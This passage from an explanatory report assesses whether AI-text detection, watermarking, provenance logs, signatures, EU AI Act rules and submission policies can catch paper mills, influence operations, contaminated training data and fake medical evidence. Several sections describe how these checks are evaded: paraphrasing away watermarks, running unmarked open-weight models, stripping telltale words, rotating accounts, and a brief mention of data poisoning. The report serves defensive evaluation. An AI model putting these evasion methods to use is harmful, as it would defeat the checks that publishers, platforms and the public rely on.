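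The difference between 99% and 20% for unaltered text is too large to be due to chance. The toolkit's settings, the length of the texts or the threshold could explain it, and any of these may differ in Google's own system. In both tests, rewriting removed most of the evidence. *VOW* compared several other schemes and found none that stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

An editor can therefore conclude little from a missing watermark. Suppose a model wrote half of the manuscripts a journal receives, all of those were watermarked, and a checker can still detect the watermark in 40% of them after editing. Then 37.5% of the manuscripts with no detectable watermark would be machine-written.

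Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a company watermarks its text at all. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same choice of words after many different openings. Because a watermark depends on the most recent tokens, the same few tokens should push a watermarked model towards or away from a word regardless of what came before them. But a model's natural word preferences may follow the same pattern, and the test can't distinguish them from a watermark.

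### When honest text carries a real mark

A genuine watermark shows that a model produced the words, but not who asked for them or who did the research, so it can still mislead an editor. An honest paper that a chatbot has rewritten will carry the same kind of mark as one that the chatbot invented. Somebody could also have a chatbot reword a colleague's article, then present the marked copy as evidence against the colleague.

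An editor also needs a way to run the check without sending a confidential manuscript to an AI company. *VOW* proposes a method in which the company commits to a key in advance and helps check the text without seeing it. The editor can then confirm that the company used that key. This keeps the manuscript confidential, but a positive result still shows only that the text matches the key.

### Models that anyone can run

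A paper mill can avoid the watermark by running an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The program that picks words from a model's probabilities normally adds the watermark. Companies such as Google run this program on their own computers, so they control every word choice. Users of an open-weight model run it themselves and can leave the watermark out.

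They lose very little quality by doing this. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Paper mills sold thousands of articles before ChatGPT existed, so their customers are unlikely to mind if the model used is three months behind the best.

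Developers could instead train a model so that its weights produce the pattern without a separate program. The first draft of the EU's code of practice suggested this for open-weight models, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. A mark in the weights would be harder to leave out by accident. But users can change the weights with further training, which may weaken the mark, and developers can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded.

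### Logs, signatures, statements and identity

The other kinds of provenance depend on different people, and each can fail in its own way.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What its absence could mean | How it could mislead about honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The model's operator | No AI, an unmarked model or rewritten text | The author used AI only for permitted editing |
| Operator's log | Every operator whose model the author might have used | No AI, another model or a deleted record | The author pasted in a finished draft for proofreading |
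| Signed file | The maker of the software or instrument, and everyone who handles the file | Usually just that nobody used signing software | The software recorded an edit wrongly |
| Disclosure statement | The author | No AI, or an author who didn't mention it | The author described light editing too broadly |
| Identity check | The person and often their employer | The person may have no institutional account | Someone else used the person's name |

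An operator's log is a stored copy of everything a model has written. A journal could submit a passage and have the log searched for close matches. The search can compare meaning as well as exact words, so it can still find a match after the text has been paraphrased. Krishna and colleagues tested this on a log of 15 million texts in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased machine texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

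A real log would be much larger, which makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose the chance that an honest passage closely resembles any one stored text is one in a billion. A search of 15 million texts would then give a false match 1.5% of the time, but a search of 10 billion would almost always give one. To avoid false matches, the operator would have to require a closer match, which would miss more paraphrased text.

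Honest authors who paste in a draft for proofreading are a harder problem for logs of chatbot output, because the chatbot returns almost the same text and the log records it. Only the author's original message would show who wrote the text first, so the operator would have to keep private conversations and let someone examine them, but many customers pay for services that delete their data. Logs would be more useful for finding bulk production, since an operator can see one account generating hundreds of papers on molecules and cancers without comparing any of them with a journal article. A paper mill can still avoid this by running an open-weight model itself.

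Signed records attach provenance to a file instead of to its words. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The software that creates or edits a file adds a record of what it did. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

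A signature survives when someone copies the whole file, but not when they copy the text into another document. A paper mill could also paste invented results into an ordinary word processor and get a valid signature on the new file. That signature would prove which program saved the file and perhaps when, but not whether the experiment took place. The version histories that NeurIPS requested from authors had a similar limitation, since a determined cheat can type out a machine's text and revise it by hand.

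Signatures would be much more useful on raw data. If a microscope signed each image when capturing it, an editor could confirm that nobody had pasted in a protein band or generated the image with AI. A forger would have to tamper with the instrument or photograph a fake sample, which both take more work than making an image on a computer. Laboratories would have to buy suitable instruments and preserve the signed originals, and an editor couldn't treat older data as suspicious just because they were unsigned.

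Requiring authors to disclose AI use is easy, but few comply. If Saad and Ting's estimates are right, only 1% to 1.5% of AI-assisted astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed it. At most about one in six of the American dissertations in which Gross and colleagues detected AI writing did so. Most authors did not report their AI use even at the cancer journals that required disclosure.

Some of these authors may have thought that light editing didn't need to be disclosed, while others may have feared that an editor would hold a disclosure against them. A disclosure is useful when it identifies the parts a reader should check more carefully. The absence of one is almost no evidence that a paper was written without AI, and a paper mill can write whatever statement the journal prefers. A false statement at least gives an editor grounds to act later.

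Identity checks verify people instead of text. ORCID, a free register that gives each researcher a permanent number, lets anyone with an email address open a record, so a number alone proves little. Stronger checks require the person to log in through their university or show an official document. These would have made it harder for paper mills to invent reviewers at Hindawi or use a doctoral student's name as guest editor without his knowledge.

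Identity checks would do much less about the people who buy papers. The customers in Richardson and colleagues' advertisements are real researchers who want a publication under their own names, so they would pass, and so would a corrupt editor. The checks would still let a journal hold a verified person responsible and recognise a reviewer who turns up again. Strict checks also create obstacles for retired scientists, independent researchers and people at institutions without a suitable login, so a journal would need another way for them to prove who they are.

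### What European law now requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems under their own names, to mark generated text in a form that software can read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains that providers must also offer a way to detect the mark to satisfy the law. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as technically feasible.

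The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December. As of 5 December 2026, that later deadline passed only three days ago, so there is no track record from which to judge the law's effect. Text generated before August doesn't need a mark. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

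Much of the help that scientists get from language models is exempt. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding on courts, distinguish these uses:

| What the model does | Must the provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Corrects grammar or lightly polishes the style | No |
| Translates the text | No |
| Writes program code | No |
| Summarises a text | Yes |
| Rewrites a text, changing its style, structure and meaning | Yes |
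| Writes new text | Yes |

These are sensible distinctions for a person to make, but a chatbot would have to make them for every request. The exceptions allow companies to leave light edits unmarked but don't require it, so a cautious company may mark everything. An editor would then find the same mark on a lightly polished paper and an invented one. If companies leave translations unmarked, an author could generate a paper in one language and translate it into another, and the final text might have no mark.

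The law does not cover AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or their outputs. A program built only to run experiments and write them up might be excluded, but a general chatbot wouldn't be excluded just because a scientist used it. The exclusion ends if people use the system or its output for another purpose, so it is unclear whether it covers a paper that a company also uses to advertise its product.

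Open-source systems have to comply, but the guidelines exempt developers who release only a model or another component. Anyone who builds such a model into a system and puts it into service under their own name becomes the provider. A paper mill in Europe that did this would be legally required to mark its own fake papers. The law also covers providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU, although it would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous seller on Telegram.

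Even a working mark would not identify the paper mill. The guidelines say that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects ordinary users' privacy, and it also means that an editor who finds a mark will learn that a model wrote the text but not which account requested it.

Article 50(4) also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to label AI text for readers if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, which can include scientific developments. They don't have to label it if a qualified person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines give academic peer review as an example of such a review, so most journal articles will need no label under this rule. An AI-written preprint about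 diet and disease that nobody had checked would probably need one.

The review must include at least a check of the facts, so a spelling check or a quick approval isn't enough. A special issue in which a paper mill's own reviewers approved its papers would presumably fail this test, but a regulator would first have to discover what the reviewers had done. An author who makes substantial changes with AI after the review also loses the exemption.

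### The code of practice

In June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, the Commission reports. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers. These signatories cover much of the market for closed models, but a signature doesn't show which kind of mark a company uses. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners on SynthID but doesn't specify whether they use it for text.

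PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary of the code, explains that most content needs at least two kinds of mark, such as a watermark and a signed record. Free-form text needs only one, because it can't carry a record of its own. Under the code, logs are more suitable for text than for images, but they aren't sufficient by themselves.

Companies will normally have to offer the public a free detection tool, but for watermarks in free-form text, the code restricts access to specialists because the results are less reliable. This fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, which say that detection should be available to anyone who may see the content. The restriction could prevent false accusations by people who don't understand the error rates, and makes it harder for paper mills to test whether their edits have removed a watermark.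 But journals can use these tools only if their editors count as specialists.

An editor also doesn't know which model an author used, so until companies' tools work together, checking one manuscript could mean using a separate tool for each company. Under the code, watermarking should be compatible by 2 February 2027.

### Rules that need no detector

Some organisations have changed what people may submit instead of trying to identify the text's origin. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would accept survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors must provide proof, and workshop reviews do not count. The rule also applies to surveys written without AI.

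Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, describe the problem behind such rules. They found 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles. Growth sped up around 2022–2023. More than five reviews of one new software standard appeared in about a month. In a sample of ten recent surveys on one topic, any two shared around 60% to 70% of their references.

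None of this proves that AI wrote the surveys. The field was already growing quickly, and authors covering the same subject are likely to cite many of the same papers. Lin and colleagues also used a free AI-text detector, a type of tool whose results vary widely. Their most useful measure, which needed no detector, was the number of authors who submitted more than three surveys in one month with fewer than two collaborators. That number rose every year. Few people can read and assess enough research to write four good surveys in a month, whatever software they use.

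arXiv's rule will almost certainly reduce the number of surveys on its own site, because it excludes any that no journal or conference has accepted. That would not show that researchers are writing fewer bad ones. A fairer test would count surveys on other preprint servers and in weak conferences as well, since authors may simply have moved there. The rule also relies on the reviewers at those conferences, some of which accepted SCIgen papers and tortured phrases for years. And a useful survey by an honest author now reaches readers months later.

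STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, instead limits each author to five submissions for its 2027 conference. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

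The five-paper limit would strongly affect one person using an automatic system. The operators of FARS would need at least 34 author names to submit all 166 of its papers to STOC. The limit would barely affect a paper mill that sells each paper to different people, because customers who want one publication each would never reach it.

Public submissions may deter some of those customers, because colleagues can see a bad paper even if the conference rejects it. The video also requires somebody to present the argument. It is a weaker check than Nihar Shah's conversations with authors at *TMLR*, because a person can read out a script that a language model wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. But a committee can ask for hundreds of videos much more easily than it can hold hundreds of interviews, and it can then interview only the authors whose videos raise doubts.

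The early evidence is discouraging if the aim was to reduce reviewers' workload. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice the roughly 800 at previous editions. The total might have been even higher without the limit, and AI had also begun to solve famous problems in the field that autumn, which gave honest researchers more to write about. Anyone can use the list to count how many authors reached five submissions. If very few did, the limit had little direct effect on the total. To learn whether the videos work, the committee would have to compare how well authors explained their papers with what reviewers later found in them.

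## Do these lessons hold where detection is meant as a safety control?

Publishers could find a fake paper years late and still do some good, because a retraction could warn later readers. AI-text detection used against propaganda, contaminated training data or unsafe medical evidence often has to work before the harm happens. It can help with all three, but recent cases give little reason to rely on it alone.

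### What a safety control has to do

A safety control is a measure that people rely on to prevent harm. A volunteer's search that finds 100 fake papers is useful even if it misses 1,000 others, because nobody had assumed that the rest were genuine. If a hospital relied on the same search to keep fake trials out of its treatment guidelines, the 1,000 papers it missed would matter far more than the 100 it found.

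Someone also has to act on each flag, and soon enough. If every fake does the same amount of harm, then:

harm prevented = recall × share of flags acted on × share of harm still to come

If a detector has 90% recall, staff act on 80% of its correct flags, and half of the harm has already happened by the time they act, the control prevents only 36% of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected paper-mill articles that Richardson and colleagues could trace, so better detection alone would not have made the publishing system a good control.

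### Four conditions that helped in publishing

Papers stay in permanent archives, which let Cabanac and Labbé search for SCIgen text years after publication. For a long time, most of the machine text came from a few programs with fixed habits, so searching for a phrase from one paper turned up others. Volunteers read the matches and could see at once that "bosom peril" was wrong. Publishers could retract bad papers, though this often took years.

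| Condition | Influence operations | Training data | Medical and policy evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text stays available | Partly, since posts and accounts disappear | Yes, if the developer keeps a copy | Yes |
| A few generators with fixed habits | No | No | Only in older papers |
| People can read the matches | Only a small share | Only samples | Yes, for the studies in one review |
| Someone can act | Each company can act on its own service | The developer can remove text before training | Publishers can retract, but others have to notice |

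### How investigators find influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind it. AI companies publish reports on the operations they find on their own services. These reports suggest that investigators rarely start by noticing that a published text sounds machine-written.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used its Claude models. Two investigations began with tips, one from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems or investigations, but mostly does not explain which signals exposed them.

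Anthropic can see what the operators asked for, while a reader has only the finished text. For example, a Kenyan operator asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The request is clearly deceptive, but any one of the tweets could have come from a real supporter who used a chatbot.

The clearest published clue in the nine cases was timing. In September 2025, supposedly independent news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. About 70 such sites, with at least 8,913 articles, shared one hosting setup, and Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency. Someone comparing the articles would have noticed the copying whether a person or a machine had written them.

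Some influence operations give a text detector almost no evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. Investigators linked them to a Chinese operation because they reposted its accounts and quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. X suspended the accounts independently.

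Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), an investigation by a security company, describes an even more extreme case. In October 2026, the Russian operation Doppelgänger used more than 1,000 accounts, most created on the same day, to publish an estimated 150,000 quote-posts in three days, with no text of their own. About 38,000 were still visible on 10 October, so X had removed roughly three quarters within days. That is far faster than journals retract papers, but many people may see a post in its first few hours.

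Prose did help in a case from August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed research centre in Israel. OpenAI does not explain how it first spotted the posts. But older methods worked well on the articles on the institute's website, which did not come from OpenAI's models. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", so the phrase, which is much like a tortured phrase, probably came from a machine translation.

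Checking an author's identity can also expose an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes articles in African news outlets by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. Investigators searched Norwegian research records and the university's library and found no trace of him. An editor could have run the same searches before publishing the articles.

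### AI text is a poor measure of harm

One operator described in the same report had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single request. OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by different accounts. One got over 150,000 views and another got 57, probably mostly because the first account had more than 600,000 followers and the second had 827. A detector would have given the two tweets similar scores.

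The operation that spread furthest relied very little on AI prose. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America at level 5 on a six-level scale of reach, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that much of the material from the campaign's front organisation was original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. A perfect detector would have classified their work as human. The campaign also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

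It is unclear how much such campaigns change people's beliefs. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), on that year's International AI Safety Report, mentions limited evidence of malicious actors using AI to manipulate people. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better but questions whether they influence public opinion. Undiscovered operations would not appear in this evidence, so the effect could be larger than it looks.

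Account behaviour may also become a weaker clue. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that imitate how people interact and adapt as they go. Such agents could avoid posting the same article at the same moment. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used, and that a large volume of AI-written political content is not by itself a swarm. A swarm would still need accounts, internet connections and a common purpose, so it would probably leave traces besides its prose.

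### Keeping generated text out of training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, which now includes a lot of text written by other models. Models trained repeatedly on such text can suffer model collapse, in which they lose rare knowledge and variety while still writing fluently. Developers could limit this by using detectors to filter their training data. Unlike an editor, they can leave out a suspicious text without accusing anyone.

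Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole collections of text instead of single documents, so that errors on individual documents partly cancel out. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They then calculate how far the collection is from human text written before language models became common:

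distance = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the list of three measurements, μ is the list of their averages in human text, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how closely they move together. If the measurements were unrelated, a collection that was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the three averages would have a distance of √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. When two measurements are related, Σ prevents the same difference from being counted twice.

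The score ranked collections by their amount of machine text almost as well when the researchers held out whole families of generators. But their first method for setting the threshold flagged about four times as many human collections as they had allowed for, so they had to recalibrate it with separate samples of human text. In their small test, they found no loss of accuracy from the contaminated text, so they couldn't show that filtering would help. Removing more text than was contaminated risked making the model worse.

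*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) provides better evidence of a benefit. The researchers used a detector's scores to set how often each text appeared in the training data. This prevented collapse in every case they tried with two models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. With equal amounts of human and machine text, their method gave better results than training on the human text alone. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for current commercial models. It does suggest that the aim should be a good mixture of human and machine text, which doesn't require removing every machine-written sentence.

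Removing every trace of AI would also be a bad idea for scientific text. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right, a filter that strict would discard most biomedical papers from 2025 but keep fabricated papers written without AI. A developer who cares about accuracy would do better to remove retracted papers, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that teaches a model some harmful behaviour, is a different problem from accidental contamination. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes research suggesting that poisoning takes relatively few resources, whatever the model's size. Myakala and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to fool their filter. Their score averages over many documents, which helps with accidental contamination but could hide a few harmful ones, which an attacker could also write by hand.

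A developer can screen stored text again when a better detector comes out, much as Cabanac screens old papers. But a model already trained on the text will keep what it learned unless the developer retrains it. Screening after training is therefore less useful than a late retraction, which at least warns later readers.

### Protecting medical and policy evidence

Screening medical and policy evidence is the safety use most similar to screening the published literature, and most of the methods that helped there still apply. The papers remain available, and systematic reviewers can read every study they include. But doctors may follow a fake result before anyone retracts the paper, and a retraction doesn't automatically change a clinical guideline that cites it.

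A screen that does well in tests can still let fakes into many reviews. Suppose a review combines 20 studies from a field in which 10% of papers are fake. Without screening, the chance that it includes at least one fake is 88%. If the reviewers use a screen with 87% recall, like the cancer classifier in its tests, and replace every flagged study with one that passes, the chance falls to about 25%. It would be higher if mills that nobody has caught write differently from known ones. A fake large trial could also outweigh several honest small ones, because reviewers usually give larger trials more weight.

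Review authors can ask for a study's individual patient records instead of trying to detect AI text. If the researchers don't provide them, the reviewers can leave the study out or analyse the results with and without it. This takes time, and honest researchers may be unable to share records for privacy reasons, but it tests the evidence more directly than running a detector on the abstract.

### Why keep using detectors?

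The main arguments for detection are that it takes few resources and that many offenders are careless. Paul Ginsparg's simple test of common words kept nearly all SCIgen papers off arXiv, while IEEE and Springer published such papers. Influence operators can be just as careless. Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. Requests this regular are easy to search for once someone has noticed the pattern.

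OpenAI argues from the Burke Institute case that a small clue can also expose a much larger operation. Anthropic argues that it may see operators planning a campaign before they publish anything, whereas a social media company usually sees the campaign only once posts are circulating. Both companies have an interest in showing that their monitoring works, but the cases support these arguments.

Detection can also make abuse harder. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid limits and detection, and Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators had to hide their locations to reach services that are closed to them. These obstacles may be minor. When ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI learned this because the user later asked ChatGPT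 to polish a progress report.

The *International AI Safety Report* finds that marking and detection tools can help researchers trace AI output when people use them properly and consistently, but that their use remains inconsistent. Cabanac's work shows that a signal can still help people clean up old text after it stops working on new text. This benefit is largest for papers, because people keep citing them for decades.

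### Why not rely on them?

*Background Report AI workstream* (2026), a policy report on AI and democracy, argues that AI has made deception faster and larger in scale, while detection, attribution and response remain "comparatively slow, costly, and technically demanding". It concludes that no single measure will be enough. The low cost of scoring a text understates the full cost of detection, because people still have to investigate the flagged texts.

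Known cases are also a biased sample. The Takaichi campaign was part of a programme that ran Chinese models on its own computers, where no American company could monitor them. If the same user had not also asked ChatGPT for editing help, OpenAI might never have learned of the campaign. These reports cover only operators who used a monitored service or made some other mistake, so we can't use the number of disrupted operations to work out what share the companies catch.

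People remove the signals they know about, as authors did with "delve". OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian website from which someone had removed the em dashes, leaving garbled text. Anthropic describes operators who kept lists of banned words in their AI agents' memory. It also describes Russian spies whose agents automatically checked whether security products recognised their malware, and rebuilt it until they no longer did. A propagandist could do the same with text, using any detector that gives instant scores.

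Defenders of detection can reply that a control doesn't have to work alone, but adding another helps only if the two miss different cases. If a text detector misses half of all operations and a check of account behaviour independently misses half, together they miss only a quarter. But if careful operators evade both checks and careless ones are caught by both, the combination still misses half. Watermarks can add only so much because some open-weight models don't mark their output, whatever Article 50 requires of companies.

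Mistakes also affect people who have done nothing wrong. In 2023 tests, detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-native English speakers as machine-generated. Pangram's detector now flags almost none of those essays, but detectors tend to be less accurate on shorter texts such as social media posts.

On a platform where ordinary people use AI, even an accurate detector could flag mostly honest posts. Suppose that users publish 10 million posts a day and that 10,000 of them come from influence operations, all written by AI. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.2% would flag 9,000 of these, along with about 20,000 honest posts. If one honest post in ten was also written with AI, the detector would flag about 900,000 more. Only about 1% of the flagged posts would then come from influence operations.

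Human readers can't easily sort out the rest by style. In a study mentioned in the Guardian article, 77% of participants mistook ChatGPT's text for human writing. Investigators would have to look into the accounts, which is how they found most of the operations. Independent investigators remain valuable. OpenAI (2025) partly based its rating of an operation called Stop News on apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

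### What to measure before relying on a detector

An organisation can estimate how often a detector misses machine-generated text by planting texts of known origin. A platform could run a small simulated campaign on closed test accounts, and a publisher could add invented manuscripts to its screening queue with senior staff's approval. The people who run the detector should not know which texts are planted. If the detector catches all of 30 planted texts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch all of about 300 to show, with the same confidence, that it misses no more than 1%.

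The people who write the planted texts should try to evade the detector, as a real offender would. They should use open-weight models, rewriting software and human editing, because a test with unedited chatbot answers would mainly measure how well the detector catches careless people. The results apply only to the evasion methods tested, so the organisation should add new methods as investigators discover them.

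The organisation also has to repeat the test whenever an important new model comes out. It should report each model separately, because an average over GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer would have hidden how badly Pangram did on the newer one. Until it has results for a new model, it should assume that the absence of a flag means very little.

An organisation that uses detection as a safety control needs to measure separately how often the detector wrongly flags honest writers. Testing on old human text is convenient, but it can't show how the detector treats people who now use AI to translate or polish their writing. Volunteers could write under observation, with and without the help that the rules allow. The organisation should then compare error rates by language, field and length of text. Before it flags anyone, it should also decide how people can challenge a flag.

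Finally, it should record when each planted text arrived, when the detector flagged it, when a person reviewed it and when someone acted. The median delay alone could be misleading, since a few slow cases may cause most of the harm. A platform might have hours to stop a false story before an election, while a developer has until the next training run begins. The seven months Hindawi needed would probably be too long for either.
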